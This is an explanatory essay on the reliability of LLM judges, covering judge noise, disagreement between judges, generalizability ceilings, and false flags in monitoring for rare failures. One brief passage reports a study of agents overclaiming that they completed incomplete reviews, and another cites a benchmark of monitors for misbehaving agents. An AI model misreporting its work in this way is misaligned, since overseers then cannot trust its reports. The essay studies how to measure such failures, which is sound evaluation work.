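Measurements on real judges show a similar trade-off. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0. The chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the part of the variation due to the prompt's wording grew nearly fivefold, though from a low level.

### How judge noise compares with response variation

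The refund figures assume that conversations vary more than the judge does, which recent measurements mostly support. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial chatbots on expert questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They collected three sets of responses from each chatbot and graded each set three times, checking 5,414 claims per set. Three judge models graded each claim by majority vote.

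| Chatbot | Accuracy | Response variation | Judge noise | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 | 0.18 | 2.0 |

The middle columns show standard deviations of overall accuracy, in percentage points. Response variation was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large as judge noise, or about 2.6 to 9.6 times as large when measured as variance. Shaik and colleagues concluded that money is better spent on collecting more responses than on re-running the judges. The ratios are uncertain because three sets of responses give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. A single judge would probably be noisier than their panel of three.

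In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for voice agents, which handle tasks such as rebooking flights over the phone. They split the variance of individual scores into three parts for each combination of agent and measure. On the judge-scored measures, differences between repeated conversations about the same task made up 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance, differences between tasks made up 0% to 47.3%, and judge noise made up 5.5% to 37.5%. In the refund example, judge noise made up 26% of the variance, which is inside that last range. Judge noise would raise the standard error of an average by about 3% at the low end of the range and about 26% at the high end.

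Judge noise can make up a larger share of the error when the conversations are all alike. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five judges scored simulated mental-health support sessions from 1 to 5. For the sessions handled by Claude Sonnet 4.6, differences between scenarios and between repeated sessions had a combined variance of 0.007. The leftover variance was 0.061, almost nine times as much. Some of the leftover was disagreement between judges about particular sessions, so 0.061 is an upper limit on the noise. The average score was still precise, because both variances were small.

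### Alerts on single outputs and fixed test sets

Noise matters far more when a team acts on single scores. Suppose a refund conversation would average 3.4 over many runs of the judge, and the shop sends an alert for any score below 3. With noise of 0.6 points, a single run will trigger the alert about 25% of the time. Scoring other conversations doesn't make this one's score more reliable, but averaging five runs on the same conversation cuts the alert rate to about 7%.

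The best number of runs depends on the conversation, since most verdicts never flip and a few flip often. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes a method that estimates each output's noise as the scores come in and gives more of the remaining runs to the noisiest outputs. To make all the average scores equally precise, a team has to allocate runs in proportion to the variance of each output's scores, so a conversation whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point needs 25 times as many runs as one with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

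Judge noise also matters when a team scores the same stored conversations on two dates. Each conversation is compared with itself, so V drops out and the standard error of the difference is √(2J/(rn)). With 100 stored conversations and one run each, the minimum detectable change is 0.24 points, all of it due to judge noise. With five runs each, it falls to 0.11. Only the product of r and n matters here, so re-running the judge reduces the standard error as much as adding conversations does, and it costs less if people have to label the added conversations.

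Testing the old and new versions of an assistant on the same fixed list of requests largely cancels differences in difficulty, but response variation and judge noise remain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that in such paired comparisons, the noise from models answering differently each time usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers greatly reduced the total noise. In a worked example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

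When a judge scores the same outputs repeatedly, its noise may matter only for close comparisons. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, ran its judge, GPT-4o mini, ten times on 200 outputs per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These widths were small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

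### Why one run cannot reveal its own noise

If the shop runs the judge once per conversation, the scores will have a variance of about 1.36. The shop can use that total to calculate a correct standard error and set correct alarm limits. But it can't tell whether 1.0 of the variance comes from the conversations and 0.36 from the judge, or all of it comes from the conversations, so it can't know how far to trust a single score or how much re-runs would help.

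KR-20, a coefficient from exam research, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. A team can compute it from a single run and may mistake it for the judge's reliability. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, but KR-20 was 0.5223 for these verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same KR-20. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied in quality.

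Measuring the noise takes at least two fresh runs on the same conversations. Half the squared difference between a conversation's two scores, averaged over many conversations, estimates J. For example, a conversation that the judge scores 4 and then 3 contributes 0.5 to the average. With 200 conversations scored twice, the estimate will usually be within about 20% of the true value if the noise is similar across conversations. If a few near-ties cause most of the flips, as in Ayyagari's tests, the estimate depends on how many near-ties happen to be in the sample, and the team will need more conversations.

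## Differences between judges and judge versions that more data does not remove

Scoring more conversations shrinks the noise in the refund assistant's average, but it can't remove an error that every score shares.

### Offsets and interactions

A judge's offset is how much higher or lower it consistently scores than careful reviewers, or than the average of several judges. *User as Code* (2026), a paper on memory systems for personal assistants, contains a nearly pure example. Gemini 3 Flash and then Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same answers from every system. On one of the two test sets, Claude scored every system 2 to 6 percentage points lower, but the headline ranking didn't change, so either judge would have worked for choosing the best system.

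A pure offset would have lowered every system's score by the same amount. The variation between 2 and 6 points is a system-by-judge interaction, meaning that a judge scores a particular system higher or lower than its usual leaning would predict. Interactions can be much larger than this. In the study that introduced CyclicJudge, Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and then judge all the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores of the models that came first and last overall.

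| Judge | Score for Gemini 3 Flash | Score for Qwen 2.5 7B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.39 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 6.09 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 5.99 | 2.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 7.16 | 2.72 |

All five judges scored the same two systems, but the gap between the two systems' scores ranges from zero to 2.7 points depending on the judge. More questions wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the 95% margin on each average is already below 0.3 points. Part of the range comes from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that gave all five systems nearly the same score, with its own tied for first place.

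In the full set of 25 averages, the offsets have a variance of about 0.34 and the interactions about 0.33. Comparing systems with a single judge therefore removes roughly half of the disagreement between judges, because the offset cancels and only the interaction remains.

An update to the judge can change its offset, and the offset may also differ between sessions. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a Claude Opus judge graded the same investment-banking slide decks twice in each of two rounds. In each round, a single grading session accounted for most of the shift between the two passes. This suggests that decks graded in the same session may share an offset, but two rounds are too few to establish it.

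### How the spread between judges compares with one judge's noise

Scores usually differ much more between judges than between repeated runs of one judge. In *MÖVE*, the German public-administration test, three judges scored the same 200 outputs on each of several measures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221 across judges and 0.043 to 0.054 across ten re-runs of one judge. The variance between judges was therefore about 5 to 17 times larger. The paper describes it as two to four times larger, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations.

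Some of the difference between the judges was an offset in their scores. For faithfulness to a source text, Mistral-Large-3's scores averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o mini's averaged 0.823. An offset alone would not change how the judges ranked the outputs, but their rankings correlated at only 0.43 to 0.68 because they applied different standards. GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link outright, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences.

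The gap is wider for subjective qualities. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had judges score emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10. Their measure of disagreement was 0.095 between two runs of one judge and 1.439 between judges, about 15 times as large. Much of the disagreement between judges came from the rubric. Rewriting it so that judges had to count specific things reduced the spread among strong judges by 85%, though a small Qwen judge barely improved.

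Averaging over many questions shrinks every source of error except the judge, so the judge's share of the error grows. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of judge accounted for over 94% of the variance of a model's average score when one judge scored one answer to each of 80 questions. By their formula, that share would be over 99% with 800 questions.

### Generalizability theory and the single-judge ceiling

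Generalizability theory is the standard way to work out which errors averaging will remove. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational tests, where several examiners may mark the same pupils. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial on applying it to scores from language models. The analyst first decides what the scores should tell apart, such as pupils or AI systems, and then which conditions could reasonably have been different, such as the judge, the questions and the run. The analyst then estimates how much variance each condition adds.

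Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* applies this to systems that answer a set of items, meaning test questions or customer requests. Each score is a sum:

score = overall mean + system + item + judge + (system × item) + (system × judge) + (item × judge) + (system × item × judge) + re-run noise

Suppose the same judges score two systems on the same items. The terms for item, judge and item × judge are identical for both systems, so they drop out of the comparison. Four terms remain. Writing V for a variance, n for the number of items, k for the number of judges and r for the number of runs, the error variance of a system's average is:

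error = V(system × item)/n + V(system × judge)/k + V(system × item × judge)/(nk) + V(re-run)/(nkr)

The reliability of the averages, which theorists call the generalizability coefficient, is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between systems:

reliability = V(system) / (V(system) + error)

Now let one judge score more and more items. Every term divided by n shrinks towards zero, but the system × judge term has no n in it. With k = 1, reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

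ceiling = V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge))

In Anand's estimates for MT-Bench, the variance between systems was 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 5 and the ceiling was 0.600, which implies an interaction variance of 0.029. A typical judge therefore raises or lowers each system's score by about 0.17 points. This shift is separate for each system, so a 95% margin for the difference between two systems is about ±0.47 points, even with unlimited questions.

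This formula covers comparisons only. Against a fixed threshold, the judge's offset adds to the error.

### How high the ceiling is

Anand collected about 350,000 judgments. Forty-two systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) answered items from three public test sets, and nine judges scored each answer three times from 0 to 5. A fourth set used a slightly different group of systems and contained items that Anand had selected because systems scored very differently on them.

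Three of the nine judges were included to widen the panel's range: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate that ran through a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models from two companies, as the main panel. The table gives the ceiling for each panel and the number of judges needed, with 30 items and three runs, to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional minimum.

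| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

No item set reaches 0.8 under a single judge when the estimate includes all nine judges, but three of the four do when it includes only the six current ones. A ceiling follows from the algebra, but its height depends on which judges a team might have picked. Applying the same formula to the 25 averages from Zhu and colleagues gives about 0.57 for MT-Bench. That is close to Anand's nine-judge figure, though it uses only five systems and includes the undiscriminating Qwen judge.

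The scoring instructions matter as much as the panel. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material, at no extra cost per call. Using people instead of models wouldn't remove the interaction. On a set of human-scored summaries, it was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for LLM judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers.

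### Comparing replies in pairs

The ceiling rose almost to 1 when the judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring one. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items, and the ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge read its answer first, and for one system the advantage was 25 points. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias but requires twice as many judgments.

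The ceiling of 0.986 is high largely because the systems were easy to rank. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, with win rates from 10% to 87%. With a single judge, Anand's interaction variance still implies a margin of about ±9 percentage points on the difference between two systems' win rates, no matter how many items the judge compares. This margin is a rough estimate because it comes from 11 systems and four judges, but it is larger than many improvements a product team would care about.

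Judges disagree more on closer contests. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. They ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the users' ranking. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. A low tau means that a judge's preferences differ from the voters', which doesn't make its verdicts wrong, but the range of values shows that the judges also disagree with one another.

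Han and Kim also tested whether more verdicts help. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably identified the system voters preferred in 22 of 23 pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. Opus failed in eight pairs and Luna in 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. In those pairs, the judge's verdicts favoured the other system or were split almost evenly. Ayyagari found similar differences between pinned judges on Arena-Hard, where Gemini and the Claude Sonnet judges ranked about 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders.

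Even where judges agree, they may not be applying the rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four older judges to rate Arena-Hard answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. On average, the five ratings left about 55% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained. Converting the verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings hid this and produced rankings that looked almost perfectly stable.

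### When the systems are versions of one product

The online shop has only one assistant, so its "systems" are the versions it releases. Between releases, the judge's bias for or against the current version is part of every score, so it cancels when the team compares Monday with Friday. The interaction between judge and version matters when a release changes how the assistant writes, because the judge may score the new style higher or lower than reviewers do.

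Published ceilings don't apply here because versions of one product are more alike than 42 assorted systems. Suppose the true quality of the shop's releases has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the judge's private bonus for each version is still about 0.17 points, the ceiling is only 0.26. If all the versions write in a similar style and the bonus shrinks to 0.05, the ceiling is 0.80. The shop would have to score several versions with several judges to find out how large the bonus is.

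Huang and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a product update. They instructed GPT-5 to listen and acknowledge feelings instead of giving advice, and three judges scored its restraint before and after the change. The score rose by 3.46 points according to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.67 according to GPT-5.4 and 1.50 according to GLM-5. The judges differed mainly on the old version, which Claude scored 5.9 and the others scored above 8, while all three scored the new version 9.3 or higher. A team using any one of these judges would have concluded that the update helped, but its estimate of the improvement would have depended on which judge it used.

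### A lenient judge and a longer reply

Suppose reviewers would pass 90% of the refund assistant's conversations, and the judge agrees with them every time. Then the assistant gets worse, and reviewers would pass only 85%. In the same week, an update makes the judge more lenient, and it now passes a third of the conversations that should fail. The dashboard still shows 90%, which is the 85% that should pass plus a third of the 15% that should fail.

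With 200 conversations in each period, the estimated change is zero with a margin of about ±6 percentage points, so the team knows it could have missed a change. The margin shrinks to ±1.1 points with 5,600 conversations per period and ±0.3 with 100,000, which makes the team more confident in a wrong conclusion.

Longer replies can also raise the score without any change in the judge. In Anand's data, longer answers to the same item tended to get higher scores, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 on the public test sets. Length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Some of this effect may be fair, since a longer answer can be more complete. To isolate the bias, a team has to compare the judge's scores with those of people who read the same replies.

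Kishore demonstrates this comparison on simulated data with a built-in bias. For every standard deviation of extra length, the judges' scores rose 0.23 points more than the human scores on a 0-to-5 scale. If the shop had such judges and an update made its replies one standard deviation longer, the chart would rise by about 0.23 points with no gain in quality. The usual checks did not reveal the bias. The average over three models and four prompts had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human average. Because all the judges preferred longer replies, the resulting score differences counted as real differences between the replies under the theory.

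### The disputed GPT-4o update

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that a judge changed silently even though its name included a fixed date. The paper studied an agent that chooses among 11 prompting strategies, such as solving a problem step by step. After each round, the agent gives a strategy more weight if the judge preferred the resulting answer and less if it didn't. A "coupling coefficient" measures how much practice on one kind of task changes the agent's final weights on another. It is zero when the weights are exactly the same with and without the practice.

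In May 2026, with GPT-4o as the judge, the coefficient averaged 1.18 over eight runs and was never below 0.74. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same dated version of GPT-4o, and the coefficient was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation.

Exact zeros would be a strange result if only the judge's preferences had changed. The agent draws its strategies at random and adjusts a weight after every verdict, so two training runs should end with at least slightly different weights, whatever the judge prefers. In Liu's baseline, even a judge that picked winners at random produced uneven weights. One would expect exact zeros if no usable verdicts reached the program and the weights never changed.

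Such a fault is quite possible, because Liu's requests to GPT-4o went through a proxy service, api2d. On 27 June, Liu ran the same version through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned in all ten runs, with averages between 0.95 and 1.25. If an update caused the zeros, someone must have reversed it within weeks, or the two services must have been running different models under one name. Liu also excluded as a "data artifact" another GPT-4o result, in which both the agent's preferences and its accuracy were zero.

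The proxy can't be the whole explanation, since 83% of runs with a Qwen judge and 97% of runs with DeepSeek judging itself also gave zero. Liu suggests that DeepSeek may have been unable to tell the answers apart. The paper also contradicts itself about whether a replication through the official service was completed or never attempted. Its significance test confirms the obvious difference between the May and June results but can't identify the cause. The raw June replies could, because blank or failed replies would suggest a fault, while ordinary verdicts would suggest a change in the judge. Until someone examines them, the difference is weak evidence of a silent update.

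### Disagreement as a reason to call a person

Disagreement between judges can help identify the cases that a person should read. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) uses it this way in GOVLLM, an open-source program that monitors whether AI systems comply with regulations. Several judges score the same output, and if their scores vary by more than a set threshold, the program sends the output to a person instead of averaging the scores. For the refund assistant, this might be a polite reply that was vague about whether the customer would get any money.

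Other studies support the idea. In *User as Code*, the second judge lowered scores mainly on ambiguous answers, and Huang and colleagues found the most disagreement in the middle of the scale, where quality is debatable. Dussert's own evidence is weak because the four judges were small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and matched the expected answers on only 51.5% to 69.1% of 49 labelled cases. With judges this inaccurate, a disagreement may just mean that one of them is wrong. On one output, their scores covered the whole scale, from 0 to 1.

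Even when all the judges agree, people may disagree with them. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team which found that when twelve judges all chose the same reply, the user who had voted agreed only 60.6% of the time. A team that sends only disputed cases to people will miss errors that all its judges make, so it should also have people check some unanimous cases.

### What panels of judges fix

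Averaging k judges divides the interaction variance by k. Anand checked this by grouping the judges into random teams of two and three, and the observed variance was within about 11% of the prediction. For a fixed number of calls, adding judges can therefore be better than adding items, though re-running one judge is still a poor use of calls. With 120 calls on MT-Bench, Anand's best plan was 30 items, each scored once by each of four judges.

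A panel can score the same conversations with no more calls than a single judge. Zhu and colleagues' method, CyclicJudge, assigns judges in rotation, so with five judges and 200 conversations a day, each judge would score 40. The judges' offsets from the panel's average then cancel out. In their MT-Bench data, with five calls per question, a single judge picked a different top model from the full panel in 51% of resamples. Having all five judges score one answer reduced this to 27%, and rotating them over five answers reduced it to 20%.

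A panel also reduces the effect of drift in any single judge. If one of five judges becomes 0.05 points more lenient, the panel's average rises by only 0.01. But the team then depends on five models that can change, and a provider that supplies several of them may update them together.

Panel members have to differ for this to work. Among open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them. *CoEval* (2026) concludes that a panel's reliability depends on its composition rather than its size. Mixing families also limits the effect of judges favouring related models, a tendency that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found to be small but consistent. However, *MÖVE* found no sign of judges favouring their own outputs, and in Anand's data self-preference explained less than 5% of the interaction.

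Adding poor judges to a good one can make the result worse. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of five judges had a tau of 0.78, below the 0.89 of its two best members. Dussert's four-judge average was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best judge alone. Giving each criterion to the judge that handled it best raised accuracy to 72.6%, but Dussert chose the judges and measured the gain on the same 49 cases, so the true gain is probably smaller.

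A panel of judges cannot remove an error that all its members share. In Han and Kim's comparisons, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the human voter 15.8% of the time, whereas independent disagreements would have coincided only 3.5% of the time. Some of these shared disagreements must come from voters with unusual tastes, because each comparison had only one vote. Anand's human-scored summaries avoid this problem because their scores are the consensus of three experts. Going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and fifty items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the correlation with the experts' ranking only from 0.60 to 0.71.

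## Counting rare failures with a judge that raises false flags

Some failures are too serious to average into a quality score. For example, the online shop wants to know how often the refund assistant reveals one customer's address to another, and whether this is becoming more common. For failures like this, the judge passes each conversation or flags it as a failure, and the dashboard shows the share flagged. Because the failures are rare, most of the flags can be mistakes even if the judge is right 99% of the time.

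### Sensitivity, false-flag rate and precision

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The false-flag rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly marks as failures. Together with the true failure rate, they determine what the dashboard shows:

flagged share = sensitivity × true failure rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true failure rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this formula for the share of answers that a judge marks as correct. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the version for failures, in a rearranged form:

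flagged share = false-flag rate + (sensitivity − false-flag rate) × true failure rate

When the true failure rate changes, the flagged share on the dashboard therefore changes by that amount multiplied by (sensitivity − false-flag rate). This factor can be small. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the best single judge flagged 29.9% of the notes with a verified omission and 9.8% of the notes in which reviewers found none. The factor is 0.20, so if the share of notes with omissions rose by 10 percentage points, the flagged share would rise by only 2 points.

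Precision, the share of flags that are real failures, depends on how common failures are as well as on the judge. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for misbehaving AI agents, calculates that a judge with 95.4% sensitivity and a 5.6% false-flag rate has a precision of about 60% when 8.1% of cases are failures. If only 0.1% were failures, the same judge's precision would be 1.7%. Psychologists call ignoring this effect the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tries to avoid it by reporting precision for a failure rate of 8%, but that figure comes from the share of user requests that are malicious, which the paper describes as only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

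### A doubling that barely shows

Suppose 0.1% of the shop's conversations contain a serious failure, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-flag rate of 1%. The table shows what happens in 100,000 conversations.

| Situation | Real failures | Real failures flagged | False flags | Flagged share | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 100 | 95 | 999 | 1.09% | 8.7% |
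| Real failures double | 200 | 190 | 998 | 1.19% | 16.0% |
| False-flag rate slips to 1.2% | 100 | 95 | 1,199 | 1.29% | 7.3% |

If the judge starts wrongly flagging one more acceptable conversation in every 500, the share of conversations flagged rises about twice as much as it would if privacy failures doubled. Someone who read a few hundred flags could probably tell which had happened, because precision, the fraction of flags that are correct, falls in the first case and rises in the second. Lee and colleagues show how to correct the flagged share using human labels.

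The doubling is hard to detect because the number of false flags, roughly 1,000, varies by chance. The multiplying factor is 0.94, so it has little effect. To detect the doubling with a 5% test and 80% power, the shop would need about 200,000 conversations in each period, which would take 100 days even if it scored all 2,000 conversations every day. With a perfect judge, it would need about 23,500 conversations, or 12 days' worth. The longer period also gives a real judge much more time to drift.

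### How MagicSchool cut its false flags

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in production at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use. False flags came to dominate the queue that its analysts review. Each evaluator checks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, stating a falsehood or stopping halfway through a reply. The evaluators don't block anything, and a separate system sends teachers real-time alerts.

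Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined all the failures and did not confirm 94% of them. A vendor's upgrade to the judge model once lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the product hadn't changed.

The team then reworked 21 evaluators. It gave 16 of them unanimous-fail panels, in which one judge model grades the same output three to five times with the same rubric. The panel flags the output only if every run fails it, and stops as soon as one run passes it, so most outputs need only about one call. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and writing and GPT-5.4 for structure and mathematics.

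The remaining change softened the rubrics. Depending on the evaluator, the judge is now supposed to pass anything that is a judgment call, ignore isolated lapses, or consider the reply as a whole instead of failing it on a single checklist item. For example, the old sycophancy rubric failed a reply with three phrases of praise close together, which caught a lot of ordinary encouragement. The new one fails a reply only if it has at least five and the praise obviously crowds out the teaching.

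To measure the effect, the team audited the flags raised on Sonnet 4.5's replies to 2,482 synthetic requests. It also wrote 570 "egregious" failures to check that the more lenient evaluators still caught severe cases.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags on the 2,482 replies | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Median evaluator's flagged share | 1.9% | 0.04% |
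| Egregious cases caught by the worst evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

These results fit the formula. The 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts, and 43 of these (0.08%) were confirmed failures, close to the 0.1% in the shop's example. The false-flag rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%. False flags are now about as common as correct ones, so precision is close to one half.

The improvement is large, but the new precision varies a lot between evaluators. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were malformed or truncated replies, and the two evaluators for those problems raised no false flags. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which only 13 were real, a precision of 22%. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the 20 flags for incomplete replies were real. They must have been false, because adding them to the 30 malformed or truncated replies would give 50 real failures, more than the 43 confirmed.)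 The starting point was also unusually bad, because two evaluators, for shallow answers and AI-style writing, had produced 61% of the original flags, and the one for shallow answers had failed more than half of all replies.

These figures come from the same replies that the team used to choose the new settings, so precision on new material may be lower. They also cover only the 21 evaluators that worked. The team left out five others, which checked whether replies followed long lists of instructions and still flagged 2% to 21% of the replies after similar changes.

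The rubrics probably contributed more to the improvement than the repeated runs did. When the team kept the rubrics fixed and went from one run to three on three critical evaluators, flags fell by about 40% on average. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute most of the gain in precision to the rubrics, although they never tested each change separately. This makes sense if many false flags come from a judge misreading an output the same way every time, since repeated runs wouldn't remove those errors. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, found that taking the majority of three identical calls changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

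Using different models may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took errors made by a specialised scoring model and checked whether LLM judges made them too. On all but one of its test sets, the LLM judges made the same errors in 30 to 36 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 14 to 20.

Voting also can't explain why the number of confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43, because a unanimous rule can only remove flags. One likely reason is that the team made parts of nine rubrics stricter to target priority failures. Another is that people checked all 88 later flags by hand, while fixed rules dismissed many of the earlier ones, possibly including some real failures.

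### What the egregious set can show

Before the changes, eight evaluators missed some of their egregious cases; afterward, every evaluator caught all of them. This is good evidence that the softer rubrics didn't make the judges overlook obvious failures, but much weaker evidence of how sensitive the judges are in production.

Rohlfs and colleagues created most of the cases by prompting a model to fail in a particular way, and wrote some by hand when commercial models refused. They kept a case only if a human reviewer found the failure unambiguous and several LLM judges agreed. This filter removes the failures that judges are most likely to miss. They acknowledge the circularity and say they found no other way to build a stable check on severe cases.

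The team also used the set to choose the settings. It rejected any version of a critical evaluator that missed even one case, including a version that passed a reply that answered a student's academic question but ignored the student's distress. Any critical evaluator the team deployed was therefore certain to score 100% on the set.

The samples are also small, with between 12 and 79 cases per evaluator. The 95% interval for the true capture rate extends down to 73.5% when an evaluator catches 12 out of 12 cases, and to 95.4% when it catches 79 out of 79. These limits apply only to other cases of the same severe, synthetic kind.

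Error rates measured on constructed cases can differ greatly from those in production. In the study of clinical notes, the most sensitive prompt flagged 6.2% of the clean notes in a constructed test set. At the same threshold, it flagged 44.2% of the production notes in which reviewers had found no omission, although the reviewers may have missed some. Its detection rate also rose, from 36.9% to 85.1%.

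MagicSchool's set is still useful as a regression test. If a new judge version misses a case that every earlier version caught, something has probably gone wrong.

### What unanimous voting costs

A unanimous rule removes uncertain flags, whether or not they are correct. Suppose each run fails a given output with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that all k runs fail it is p^k:

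| Chance that one run fails the output | Flagged by three runs | Flagged by five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 30% | 3% | 0.2% |

The panel rarely flags an acceptable output that a single run would fail 30% of the time. But a panel of five misses about five in six subtle failures that a single run would catch 70% of the time. Egregious failures belong in the top row, so the team can't use a perfect score on them to estimate how many failures it is missing from the other rows.

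Panels that require every run to flag a failure also amplify judge drift on borderline failures. If a slightly more lenient judge catches a failure 80% of the time instead of 90%, the chance that five runs all flag it falls from 59% to 33%. The measured rate of such failures would drop sharply even if the monitored system hadn't changed.

The losses are unlikely to be spread evenly over kinds of failure. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged how agents reported 774 incomplete reviews, and gave the same verdict in all eight runs for 91.1% of them. In 43 of the 69 reviews with split verdicts, the runs disagreed about whether the agent had claimed to have covered everything or had merely failed to mention the gap. A team that required unanimity before flagging a false claim would lose mostly cases like these, and would undercount false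 claims.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which a panel accepts a database query only if every member considers it correct. They used different models instead of repeated runs and tried every panel that six models could form. Larger panels accepted fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. Sensitivity minus false-flag rate was just under 0.4 for the best single judge and only slightly better for pairs and trios. Requiring unanimity therefore did little to help panels tell correct queries from wrong ones.

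MagicSchool keeps some of the failures that its panel doesn't flag unanimously by recording split verdicts in a separate, low-priority list. However, the panel stops at the first pass, so an output that passes the first run can't be distinguished from one that would have passed every run. With a panel of three runs and a type of failure that each run catches 70% of the time, 34% of such failures reach the main queue, 36% reach the list of split verdicts, and 30% reach neither because the first run passes them. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this acceptable for a queue that guides product decisions, but not for a system that has to stop harmful replies before students see them.

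### Failures that nobody flags

A low flagged share can also mean that the evaluator misses many failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated check on a food-and-drink ordering assistant with a human review of every transcript. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, such as orders that didn't go through after the customer confirmed them.

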